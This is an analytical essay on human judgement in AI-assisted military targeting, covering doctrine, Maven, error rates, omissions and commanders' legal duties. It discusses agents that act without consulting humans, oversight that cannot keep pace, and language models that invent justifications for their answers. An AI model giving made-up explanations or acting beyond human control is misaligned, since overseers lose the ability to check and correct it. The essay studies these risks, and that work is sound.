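# Human judgement in AI-assisted targeting: can commanders review what an algorithm leaves out?

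## What does a commander decide, and what does an AI decision aid do?

AI-assisted targeting uses artificial intelligence to help armed forces find, identify and choose what to attack. Software searches drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and written reports for possible targets, military staff check the results, and a commander approves the attack. The United States has installed such systems in its headquarters around the world. Ukraine uses one called Delta, and Israel has used several, including Lavender, which proposes people as targets. Under the law of armed conflict, humans remain responsible for an attack, however much software helps prepare it. Officers, lawyers and engineers disagree about how well a person can meet that responsibility when software has done most of the searching.

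### One target, from detection to approval

In an invented example, a drone films long vehicles driving into a warehouse outside a port at night. An imagery analyst thinks they may be missile launchers and reports the building as a possible target. Under *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual of targeting doctrine, a targeting specialist then opens an electronic folder on the warehouse. Intelligence staff add what they know about the building's use to the enemy, its location and its weak points. If the commander sees a high risk that the staff have misread the building, outside intelligence agencies can check their assessment, though the manual doesn't require this. A validation board then decides whether an attack would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law and the rules of engagement, which are the force's orders on when it may fire. If so, the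 warehouse goes on the joint target list.

A subordinate commander nominates the warehouse for attack in a given period. Weapons specialists work out which munition would destroy it, trained analysts estimate the harm to civilians nearby, and planners look for aircraft. The joint force commander, the officer in charge of the whole operation, sees the warehouse only after these steps, as one entry on a prioritised list. The commander can approve, reject or change the list.

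By that point, specialists have condensed the folder into a target brief, and planners have briefed the commander on a summary of the plan. So even without AI, a commander decides using information that other people selected. But the commander can send for the analyst and ask what else the drone filmed that night.

### The targeting cycle

The warehouse has now gone through four of the six phases of the joint targeting cycle. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) lists the same six under slightly different names.

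| Phase | Who does what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | The commander sets aims, priorities and limits, and may delegate the power to validate targets | Targeting guidance |
| 2. Target development | Staff study the enemy's forces as systems, build folders and validate targets | Target lists |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Specialists match weapons to targets and estimate the effects, civilian harm included | Weapon options and harm estimates |
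| 4. Commander's decision and force assignment | The commander rules on the prioritised list; planners assign forces | An approved list and orders |
| 5. Mission planning and execution | Units plan the mission, check the target again and attack | The strike |
| 6. Assessment | Analysts judge the damage and whether to attack again | Advice for the next round |

In NATO operations, the alliance's political council must first approve the broad sets of targets from which the military may choose. Both doctrines also keep a no-strike list, a database of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. The law equally protects a hospital that is missing from the list, but checking a target against the list will not identify it as protected. Staff also rank the targets on a draft list. Because the list often holds more targets than the force can hit, they draw a cut line across it, and the force will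 probably not attack targets below the line in that period.

Deliberate targeting suits a building, because it deals with targets that the staff know about in advance and have planned for. But the staff may have only minutes to deal with a launcher that drives out of the warehouse. Doctrine handles such targets of opportunity through dynamic targeting, usually within the current 24 hours. The staff find the launcher, fix its position and identity, track it, decide whether and how to strike, engage it and assess the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff demand the same diligence as in deliberate targeting but accept that the staff may know the target in less detail. In US doctrine, only the joint force commander can apply the narrower label "time-sensitive target", which means accepting a higher risk in order to hit something especially dangerous or fleeting. NATO allows such a strike by either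 route, depending on the time available.

The planned route is slow. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, puts the standard cycle for planned air strikes at 72 hours from guidance to take-off. One of the two researchers saw this frustrate General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq and had to wait three or four days to hit targets that had suddenly become urgent. The dynamic route could not handle them because it relies on a small number of aircraft held on alert. These limits are much of the reason militaries want AI in targeting.

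### The rules that bind the decision

Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions sets out three rules that apply on both routes. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but its forces work under the same three principles.

Distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52) allows attacks only against combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii)) forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The harm estimate from phase three informs this judgement, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow commanders to decide by numbers alone. They require cases above a set level of expected harm to go to the defence secretary or the president.

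Precautions in attack (Article 57) are duties of conduct. Armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be unlawful. The duty to verify falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which includes the staff as well as the commander. NATO defines "feasible" as what is practicable in the circumstances, using all the information reasonably available. Under its doctrine, people who carry out an attack are also judged on both the facts they have and those they "should reasonably have obtained". Lawyers express the same idea as the standard of a reasonable commander, so information that never appeared on the screen still has legal weight.

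### What a decision aid does

A decision aid, called a decision support system in the military literature, is software that gathers, filters, ranks or recommends, but leaves the formal decision to a person. Armed forces have used such tools for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that computes an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The program follows a formula, so the same input always gives the same output.

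Unlike software that follows rules written by programmers, a machine-learning system labels an object a missile because the object resembles things labelled "missile" in its training data. This makes it harder for a user to know what the label is based on. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, explains this difference in its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that the word "support" assumes the software strengthens the human role, when in many cases it appears to weaken that role.

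The best-documented American example is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, and the data company Palantir is its main builder. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works.

The system first fuses data, putting drone video, radar images, signals intelligence and documents on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models then search live video and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a potential target, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. The boxed object is in effect a target proposal, which a user can select and carry forward without leaving the program. Large language models also look for patterns across thousands of detections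 and help staff draft courses of action.

Maven also matches weapons to targets. It proposes and ranks aircraft or other strike assets near the chosen target, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Decision aids can also rank the targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe an aid that would give an artillery staff the likely threats, their priority and the units best placed to hit them. Separate programs often estimate civilian harm, and the ICRC counts collateral damage estimation and the modelling of weapons effects among the aids that commanders may draw on. It holds that no such output can replace a person's legal judgement on whether the expected harm is excessive.

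### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The figure that made Maven famous comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps ran to develop the system. Probasco (2024) reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* that a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. However, the 2003 cell was fighting a war, while the corps was firing at practice targets. The comparison is also about efficiency and doesn't show how often either cell picked the wrong target. Retired Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the work at the corps, has described a smaller saving on a bigger job. He said Maven let a staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower, according to Hvylya, a news site relaying The Economist.

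Probasco wrote that Army leaders hope for units that make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and the ones they dismiss. If all 20 members of a unit did nothing but make these decisions, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

The 2026 war with Iran brought something like this tempo into combat. In its first 24 hours the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. CSIS puts that at ten times what was possible before the system existed. The strike rate doesn't show how long each target was reviewed, because American regional commands keep target folders on likely enemies long before any war. Some of the targets may have had months of study, and others very little.

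### Where the line with autonomous weapons blurs

Maven is a decision aid, not an autonomous weapon. Nadibaidze and colleagues define an autonomous weapon as a weapon system that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. With a decision aid, a person has to approve the use of force first. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI tools reduce work that took hours, and sometimes days, to seconds.

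The two halves of that statement are in tension. When someone approves a target in the Army's version of Maven, the software itself passes the target data and the fire order to the artillery, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe. The approval is then the main thing separating this chain from an autonomous one, and it can involve little judgement. The ICRC warns that when one program merges analyses that different people used to perform, the person at the end may be left only to say yes or no. That person then has to decide whether to trust the program, which gets harder as the program takes over more steps.

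According to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, the same work ran through eight or nine systems before Maven, and people moved detections from one to the next by hand. This was slow and prone to error, but it also meant that several people saw the target, and any of them could have objected.

An AI decision aid could ease this worry by giving staff more time for doubtful cases. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. The commander decides whether to use the time saved to examine each target for longer or to take on more targets. The public figures on Maven so far cover the number of targets and staff, not the time spent on each target.

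### Two kinds of error

Suppose that 100 lorries are on the roads around the port and ten of them carry missiles. The aid marks twelve lorries as targets, of which eight carry missiles and four carry flour. The four flour lorries are false positives, civilian objects marked as targets. The two missile lorries it missed are false negatives, real targets left unmarked.

The commander sees twelve lorries and, by ordering a second look at each, might well find the flour. But checking those twelve, however carefully, will not reveal the two missile lorries among the other 88, which may be the ones about to fire.

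The reviewer may not even learn about the flour. A bakery's delivery records may be in a database that nobody connected to the system, or the drone may have filmed the loading but the clip on the screen starts ten minutes later. Such a gap is an omission, meaning information or an option that existed, or that the staff could have obtained, but that did not reach the decision-maker because of the aid's sources, features, thresholds or display. The reviewer then sees a lorry that looks like a launcher, with nothing to suggest otherwise, and has a duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. Can a commander who reviews a selection, but did not make it, find what it left out?

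## Where does a decision aid leave things out or settle what is relevant?

A fact can drop out at any point between the drone's camera and the commander's screen. Before the software runs, people also make several choices that limit what it can find. A reviewer will notice few of the gaps, because the screen looks the same whether a fact was left out or never existed.

### From the source to the screen

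A decision aid can search only the sources that someone has connected to it. According to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, officials use Maven to process about 6 million pages of text a day, in addition to the data feeds at Central Command. At two minutes a page, 25,000 people would need a full working day to read them. But if nobody has obtained the bakery's delivery records, the size of the collection won't help show that the lorries are carrying flour.

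In *Deciding under algorithms*, the independent legal researcher Geairon points out that wartime datasets often miss improvised repairs to infrastructure and the informal routes by which people receive aid and reach basic services. A model that predicts the effects of a strike on such a route will underestimate the harm, even though nobody decided to ignore it. Geairon also sees a benefit in these models. Before an attack on an electrical substation, a simulation could estimate how long the power would be off and how that would affect hospitals and the water supply, whereas a planner without one would have only a general idea.

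The aid may also use the right source but rely on an outdated entry. Perhaps the warehouse was an army depot when an analyst entered it in the database, but a bakery has rented it since. According to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, an analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, faulty historical data appear to explain the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

Even when the source is current, the software may not recognise what it shows. *‘Constant care’ must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) gives the example of people in wheelchairs. If few of them appear in the training data, an aid that looks for civilians near a target may fail to detect them, and the harm estimate would then leave them out even though the camera had filmed them.

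The aid marks an object only if its score passes a threshold, and the two missile lorries outside the port fell short of it. An object that passes may still rank below the cut-off. The ranking depends on the criteria the designers chose. If an aid ranked aircraft only by time to strike, distance and fuel, it would ignore bomb size, and an aircraft with a smaller bomb could come last because it was further away.

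The remaining information has to fit on a display. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays the journalist Katrina Manson's account of an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", though he could see little of why the machine had flagged each target.

Staff without an aid see no more than this, and probably much less. According to CSIS, American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage. In 2022 the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. But staff know when they haven't watched the footage. Once software has searched all of it, they can mistake an unmarked lorry for one that someone has checked.

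### The choices behind a classification

In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, the legal scholar Wolf (2025) divides target verification into stages and asks how a civilian could become a target at each one. Wolf illustrates the stages with press accounts of two Israeli systems, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?", the second of which reportedly alerted operators when a listed person came home. The accuracy of those accounts is disputed, but Wolf's division into stages doesn't depend on it.

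| Stage | The question | How a civilian becomes a target |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Which class of people or objects may the force attack? | The class itself includes civilians |
| Choice of method | Will soldiers on the spot, analysts at a desk or an aid with a human reviewer sort people into targets and non-targets? | The chosen method makes more mistakes than another would |
| Choice of features | Which signs count as evidence that someone belongs to the class? | Civilians show the same signs |
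| Classification | Does this person show the signs? | The software misreads the data and the reviewer misses it |
| Identification and location | Is the man in this house the man on the list? | Somebody else is carrying his phone |

Wolf found few signs that states intend to use AI for legal qualification, though they use it to classify people. Lawyers and commanders still decide which groups count as lawful targets. Wolf also warns against assuming that an aid will make more mistakes than people. If it makes fewer, choosing it is a way to protect civilians.

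By the time someone reviews a strike for approval, other people have already chosen the class, the method and the features, perhaps months earlier and for thousands of cases at once. A mistake in those choices doesn't look like a mistake in any single file, because the software can apply a bad feature perfectly and the reviewer can confirm that it did.

Identification adds a risk that older procedures largely avoided. A soldier who meets someone in enemy uniform only has to classify that person, whoever it is, and a soldier looking for one named commander only has to identify him. When an aid picks names out of a database, both classification and identification are needed, because somebody then has to find the person. Wolf describes a state that classifies people by their digital records, identifies them with surveillance cameras and locates them by their phones. If classification and identification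 were each right nine times in ten, and their errors were independent, only 81 strikes in 100 would reach a person who was correctly listed.

In Wolf's reading, the legal duty to verify a target covers every stage of targeting. Otherwise a force could carefully establish that a factory is a military objective, then order its pilots to fly too high to distinguish it from the civilian factories next to it.

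### How weak signs become one score

The choice of features has the most influence on what counts as relevant. Wolf distinguishes legally determinative features, which make someone a lawful target, from proxy features, which only correlate with such facts. Carrying munitions for an armed group is legally determinative. Even a uniform is a proxy, because soldiers are lawful targets as members of the enemy's forces, whatever they wear. In a war between regular armies, uniforms are so reliable a proxy that the difference hardly matters.

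Fighters who live among civilians and wear no uniform show only weak signs of being fighters. According to media reports that Wolf cites, the signs Israel used included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. None of these makes anyone a lawful target, and each is weak evidence on its own.

Weak signs are stronger evidence in combination, and Wolf calls such a combination a composite proxy feature. In Wolf's illustration, someone who shows all ten signs has a 90% probability of belonging to the target class. With nine signs the probability falls to 80% or 75%, depending on which one is missing, and with eight to perhaps 70%. A feature can also count against membership. If the group has almost no women in it, learning that the person is a woman might cut the probability from 90% to 0.1%.

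In an invented population where 2% of adults are fighters, the odds that any one adult is a fighter are 1 to 49. If each of ten signs is twice as common among fighters as among civilians, each sign an adult shows doubles those odds. One sign raises them to 2 to 49, a probability of about 4%, and all ten raise them to 1,024 to 49, or about 95%.

This works only if the signs are independent. A family that has fled its home changes its address and may also buy new phone cards and join new chat groups, all for the same reason. If the ten signs are really five signs counted twice, the correct odds are 32 to 49, a probability of about 40%, but the score is still 95%. A model can learn to correct for this if its training data include enough displaced families, but not if it was trained before the families fled.

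Bruun and Bo, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, give a similar case. Designers might treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of the enemy without knowing that migrant workers use them heavily. Knowing that someone is a migrant worker would clear him, but the features don't include that fact. Bruun and Bo also mention rifles, which people in some places carry for hunting or at festivals.

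A decision aid can come to rely on a bad proxy without anyone choosing it. Wolf describes training data in which most of the targets come from one ethnic group and most of the civilians from another. The software may treat dress or appearance as a sign that someone is a target, and then flag civilians when the force uses it in a town where everyone belongs to the first group. The ICRC points out that assumptions about what measurable attributes mean can arise within a machine-learning system itself, which makes them harder to test. A reviewer who sees a score of 95 can't tell from the number whether it is based on ten signs or on one sign that the software has counted several times.

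### An invented example: one million adults

The figures in this example are invented. A decision aid searches the records of 1,000,000 adults, of whom 20,000 are fighters and the rest civilians. It flags 80% of the fighters and 1% of the civilians, so its list contains 16,000 fighters and 9,800 civilians. This means 38% of the people on the list are civilians, and 4,000 fighters are missing from it.

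The supplier could truthfully advertise this aid as 98.6% accurate, because it classifies 98.6% of the population correctly. The list of flagged people is much less accurate because there are 49 civilians for every fighter, so even 1% of civilians is a lot of people. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of. Statisticians normally use "false positive rate" for the share of civilians that the aid flags, which is 1% here. Wolf's worked figures use it for the share of flagged people who are civilians, which is 38% for the same list.

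Moving the threshold changes both kinds of error, in opposite directions:

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of the list that is wrong | Fighters missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (50% of fighters, 0.1% of civilians) | 10,000 | 980 | 9% | 10,000 |
| Middle (80% and 1%) | 16,000 | 9,800 | 38% | 4,000 |
| Loose (95% and 5%) | 19,000 | 49,000 | 72% | 1,000 |

As the threshold drops, each fighter added to the list comes with more civilians. Going from the strict threshold to the middle one adds about three civilians for every two fighters, while going from the middle to the loose one adds about 13 civilians for every fighter. So ordering more targets can in effect mean accepting a much worse list, even if nobody at headquarters thinks of it that way.

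Wolf makes the same point with different numbers. Suppose someone who shows all the signs has a 99% chance of being a target, but only half of the real targets show all of them. A list of people who show every sign will then include few civilians but miss the other half of the targets. Including people who show 90% of the signs adds both targets and civilians. Wolf expects the commander to quantify both errors and weigh them. Changing the threshold can't reduce both at once, but better features or sources could.

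The quality of the list also depends on where the force uses the aid. If it took the same aid, at the middle setting, to a region with only 2,000 fighters among its million adults, the list would have 1,600 fighters and 9,980 civilians, so 86% of it would be wrong. Each entry would look as convincing as before. The aid might do even worse, because its error rates could also rise. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that machine-learning systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data. Their example is a model trained to find flooded buildings in aerial images of Houston, which would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia.

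A commander can't tell from the original list of 25,800 names that about 9,800 are civilians, or which ones they are. Estimating the number requires someone to have tested the aid on people whose status the staff already knew by other means. The list also omits people who scored just below the threshold, and any fact that would have taken a listed person off it.

The missing fighters are even harder to find because they are scattered among 974,200 unlisted adults, roughly one in every 244. If the staff investigated 1,000 unlisted people at random, they would expect about four to be fighters. That could give a rough idea of how many the aid is missing, provided the staff could recognise the four without using the same aid, but it wouldn't identify the other 3,996.

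### The triage trap

A commander can go wrong by trusting an entry on the system's list too much, or by never learning what the list left out. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, argues that armed forces confuse these two failures. In automation bias, the commander can see several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the machine recommended it. In the triage trap, the system has filtered out the other possibilities before the commander looks, so the commander sees one target and can only approve or reject it.

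Talbert contrasts the triage trap with the case of the American Patriot missile batteries in 2003. Their crews trusted the system's automatic threat labels over human observations that contradicted them, which contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft. This case differs from a triage trap because the crews had the contrary evidence but gave it too little weight.

Talbert explains the trap through a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. That side's AI system was watching a hotel's surveillance cameras for a member of the opposing team. The target left by a side exit with his head lowered and in a simple disguise. The system had not learned to match that posture, so it ranked the camera's feed below others with stronger matches. Later, after another sensor suggested that he had gone, an analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised his uneven walk. Nothing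 had malfunctioned. Talbert offers this as an illustration, not proof, and adds that an enemy can learn to exploit the same weakness. Accounts of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert, which Talbert admits are short on detail, describe decoy artillery that drew strikes away from the real guns.

The hotel feed shows that the two failures are hard to separate. The system had demoted the feed without deleting it, so the analyst could open it at any time, but had no reason to look until the second sensor happened to provide one. Much of what an aid leaves out is probably like this, available in principle but never opened. Talbert partly concedes this when discussing the press accounts of Lavender, in which other options either never reached the reviewer or were only nominally available.

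Which failure a reviewer falls into depends largely on time. A reviewer with an hour might scroll down to the demoted feed, but one with 72 seconds will not. Trust also matters, because automation bias can keep reviewers in the triage trap. Talbert calls "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre, and staff who believe it have no reason to open the other feeds.

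The distinction is still worth keeping because the two failures need different remedies. Training can make a reviewer more sceptical of the target on the screen, but it can't reveal a lorry that the system left out. Talbert wants military doctrine to require that systems show rival explanations, other targets and their own uncertainty in certain kinds of decision, even when this slows the decision. In a particular case, one can ask whether the reviewer could have found the alternative with the access and time available. If not, more scepticism would have made little difference unless it led the reviewer to refuse the strike altogether.

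### When the aid chooses what to look for

So far people have set the sources, the features and the threshold, even if they did so long before the strike. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, examines software that takes over some of these choices while it runs. This software, called an agent, is a large language model connected to tools such as databases and search. It plans a series of steps, carries them out, checks the results and repeats until it reaches its goal.

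Davidovic is mainly concerned with agents that take over data fusion, the first step in Maven. In older systems, programmers had to specify in advance what should trigger an alert, such as an object crossing a perimeter. A commander could instead tell an agent in plain language that a hostage may be in one of several lorries, and the agent would work out which cameras, reports and intercepts are relevant.

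Davidovic picks out four features that make agents attractive for this work. The first is initiative. An agent can send another drone to look, switch to a different kind of analysis or accept a lower level of confidence, all without consulting a human. It also decides when to consult one. The second is interpretation. If a drone shows four vehicles and a patrol reports "a small convoy", an agent can treat the mismatch as significant in itself, where older software would average the reports or discard one.

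The other two are goal-directed behaviour and dynamic memory. An agent told to maintain air superiority over a sector breaks the order into smaller goals and reorders them when a new radar track appears. It also keeps and draws on a record of past observations. For example, it may raise its threat rating for an area that was low-threat six hours ago because a similar pattern once came before an ambush.

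In Davidovic's view, each advantage also transfers authority to the agent. The agent decides when the evidence is sufficient and interprets what it means, by a process that is hard to inspect. When it breaks an order into smaller goals, it can change what the commander intended. Its memory can also lead it to treat two situations differently when they look identical to an observer, who then can't tell whether the agent knew something more or made a mistake.

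Davidovic then sets a deliberately low bar for human judgement, which is that a person's thinking must at least be part of the explanation of why the force struck this target and not another. Data fusion and intelligence analysis supply most of that explanation. Davidovic argues that if agents do this work, people no longer exercise any effective judgement in that part of the process, and such agents can't meet the demand for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" that recurs in international talks on AI weapons. This conclusion applies only to some agents, mainly those that do data fusion or manage a battle where lives are at stake.

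Davidovic answers three objections. One is that developers exercise judgement when they design and test the agent. Davidovic accepts that human judgement isn't needed at every step, but thinks an agent that rewrites its own sub-goals puts too much distance between the developer's intentions and the strike. Another is that people could supervise the agent as it works. Davidovic replies that it processes so much so quickly that supervisors would need a second AI tool to follow it. They would then be judging whether the software was performing normally, rather than whether the building is a bakery.

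The last objection is that a human still makes the final decision. Davidovic replies with an example about a police officer and a prosecutor. The officer reports that the accused owns the right type of gun and that someone similar was seen near the crime, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor then charges the accused, who is innocent. Most people would say this happened because the officer left out the video, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

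That leaves two possible responses. One is to ban such agents from these tasks, which Davidovic rejects as unrealistic because armed forces are already adopting them. The other is to stop treating human judgement as the main safeguard where it can't be effective and a final human signature is "little more than window-dressing". Davidovic would put the effort into new methods of testing, controls that no language model interprets, and limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome.

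### Could a log or a list of alternatives restore judgement?

When Davidovic wrote, it was unclear how far armed forces had got with such agents. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched a programme that closely fits the description. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department stresses that the network doesn't select or strike targets on its own, but Davidovic's argument is about the earlier step, where software turns the findings into options.

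The story of the prosecutor proves less than Davidovic needs. It shows that the result depends largely on who filters the evidence, which was equally true when a human analyst wrote the target brief. But when an agent makes the selection, there is no person to ask what was left out and why. The strong conclusion therefore depends on whether there is another way to find this out.

A log is the obvious way to check what a decision aid left out. Probasco and colleagues recommend that units routinely record how they use decision aids. Geairon adds that lawyers can't judge a past strike unless they can trace how the information entered the decision. Ordinary software can reliably record, for example, that the agent searched 12 of 179 feeds, lowered its confidence threshold at 02:14 and dropped a report about flour.

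The agent's own account of its reasons deserves less trust. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which language models made up justifications that suited the user's expectations and did not reflect how the models had reached their answers. They also cite evidence that such explanations can make people more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, regard tracing an output back to its sources as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, since knowing which data weighed most doesn't explain why the attack was right.

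Logs are also long, and most people would read them after the strike. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), an American defence intelligence security official described keeping track of how every agent performs as a major challenge and said that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. A log can therefore help an investigator establish what an agent left out and help engineers fix it, but it will rarely help a commander who has to decide before the strike.

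The aid could show alternatives on the screen, where the commander would see them in time. Next to "missile launchers, 70%" it could show "delivery lorries, 25%", along with the evidence that would settle the matter. But the agent would also choose the alternatives, and it could offer two that nobody would take seriously. People can get round this by requiring the aid always to show the likeliest civilian explanation, the targets that fell just below the cut-off, the age of each record and a few discarded reports picked at random. An ordinary program could enforce several of these rules without a language model to interpret them, which is the kind of control that Davidovic recommends. The ICRC suggests designing aids so that users can check an output against another source of information, which would catch some errors that rearranging the same data could not reveal.

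With measures like these, a person's judgement could again help explain why the force struck one building and spared another. Davidovic's conclusion therefore seems too strong if applied to every agent that does data fusion. It holds better for an agent that chooses its own sources and works too fast for anyone to look at the alternatives. Such agents may become the most common kind, since speed is the reason for buying them. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

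Neither remedy helps with a source that was never in the system. A log of 179 feeds won't show that a 180th is missing, and an agent can't list an explanation that depends on records it has never had. To find out about the flour, someone on the staff would have to wonder who rents the warehouse and then ask.

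## Must a commander answer for what the aid left out?

Suppose that nobody asks. The force bombs the warehouse at night, eleven bakers die, and the commander truthfully tells the investigators that nothing on the screen mentioned a bakery. One argument holds that this answer isn't enough. It has four steps:

1. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target.
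2. The law judges them on the information reasonably available at the time, which can be more than the screen showed.
3. The aid settles which of the available information reaches the screen.
4. So a commander who relies on the aid must account for its selection, including what it left out.

Several writers have made parts of this argument, but few have made all of it. Wolf makes the central legal point that the duty to verify already applies when someone chooses the features, long before anyone looks at a particular target. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, argues that AI shapes which information gets priority and which options look credible, and concludes that "Accountability begins long before a commander authorizes the use of force". Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal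 Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, add that commanders must seek out the information reasonably available to them and may not blindly accept what a system recommends. None of these writers thinks that a commander commits a crime whenever software omits a fact.

Answering for an omission can mean having to explain why it was reasonable to rely on this aid, with these sources, for this kind of target, or it can mean being punished by a court for the result. The four steps support requiring an explanation much better than they support punishment, because none of them concerns what the commander knew or intended.

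### How much checking is feasible?

The duty to verify is the firmest part of the argument, since it comes almost word for word from Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I. Wolf thinks the duty is probably also customary law, which would bind states that never joined the protocol. The difficulty is that the article only requires commanders to do what is "feasible" to verify a target.

Whether a precaution is practicable depends on both humanitarian and military considerations, which Wolf points out is unusual. A state can argue that a particular check would be too burdensome, but it can't use that argument to escape the ban on deliberately attacking civilian objects. In Wolf's reading, a precaution is feasible when the harm it spares civilians outweighs its military drawbacks, such as delay, extra staff or targets that escape.

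A check might halve the number of wrong targets on a list but delay every strike by an hour. If two in ten proposed targets are wrong, the check removes ten wrong targets from a list of 100. If only one in 100 is wrong, it removes one from a list of 200, with the same delay per strike. The law may therefore require the check for the less accurate list but not for the more accurate one.

A commander can't do this weighing without some idea of how often the aid is wrong. Wolf therefore names measuring the error rate as the first possible precaution when a force classifies people by proxy features. No one can list the facts that an aid has failed to show, but a force can estimate how often it misses something important by testing it on old cases that investigators have since resolved. A commander who never asked whether such a test existed will find it hard to explain why relying on the aid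 was reasonable.

How much a force loses by stopping to check also depends on who sets the pace. The enemy sets it when a launcher is about to fire, but a headquarters that wants 1,000 targets a day sets its own. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a party that deliberately compresses the time for verification can't then plead lack of time. This seems right for a force that hurries for no particular reason. But speed can be a real military advantage, and Wolf's weighing allows a state to count it, so states and campaigners will probably keep disagreeing about when hurrying is justified.

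What a commander can feasibly do also depends on rank. The headquarters that installed Maven can connect a new database to it and test it on a thousand old cases. A brigade commander can't, but can ask who rents the building, demand a second source or refuse the strike. "The commander" in the argument's last step is therefore several people, each of whom can answer only for the part of the selection they had the power to change.

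### Constant care and the rule of doubt

The duty of constant care in Article 57(1) covers military operations, a wider term than "attacks". It plausibly includes setting an aid's threshold for a whole campaign, or deciding to stop updating one of its sources, even before any strike results. "Constant" means that the duty doesn't end once the staff have validated a target, so an entry that was correct in March may need checking again in September. But the article lists no specific steps, so it is hard to say when a commander has breached the duty. Article 57(1) helps the argument mainly by making it hard to claim that the duty to protect civilians starts only when a target appears on the screen.

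Under the rule of doubt in Article 50(1), an attacker must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as places of worship, homes and schools.

States differ over how much doubt triggers the presumption that a person is a civilian. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information reasonably available from all sources. The United States long denied that customary law contained such a presumption. In July 2023, however, the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise.

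An omission can keep this rule from applying. When the file describes the building as a bakery, the presumption applies and the staff need evidence to overcome it. But nobody has a reason to start from the presumption if an outdated entry describes the building as an army depot, because the fact that would have created doubt is missing.

The rule about doubt can deal with gaps that somebody has noticed. If the staff know that their property records stop in 2021, they have a specific doubt about any building that may have changed hands since then, and they should resolve it or hold fire. Treating the mere possibility of an omission as a doubt would forbid nearly every attack, because every file leaves something out. For gaps that nobody has noticed, the argument has to rely on what a reasonable commander would have found out.

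### The reasonable commander

Lawyers trace this standard to the trial of General Lothar Rendulic, who commanded German troops retreating through northern Norway in late 1944. Rendulic believed that Soviet forces were close behind, so he ordered his men to remove the population of Finnmark and destroy their homes to deny the Soviets shelter. The pursuit he feared never came. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg accepted that, in hindsight, the destruction might well look unnecessary. It convicted him on other charges but acquitted him on this one, because it judged the situation as it had appeared to him at the time.

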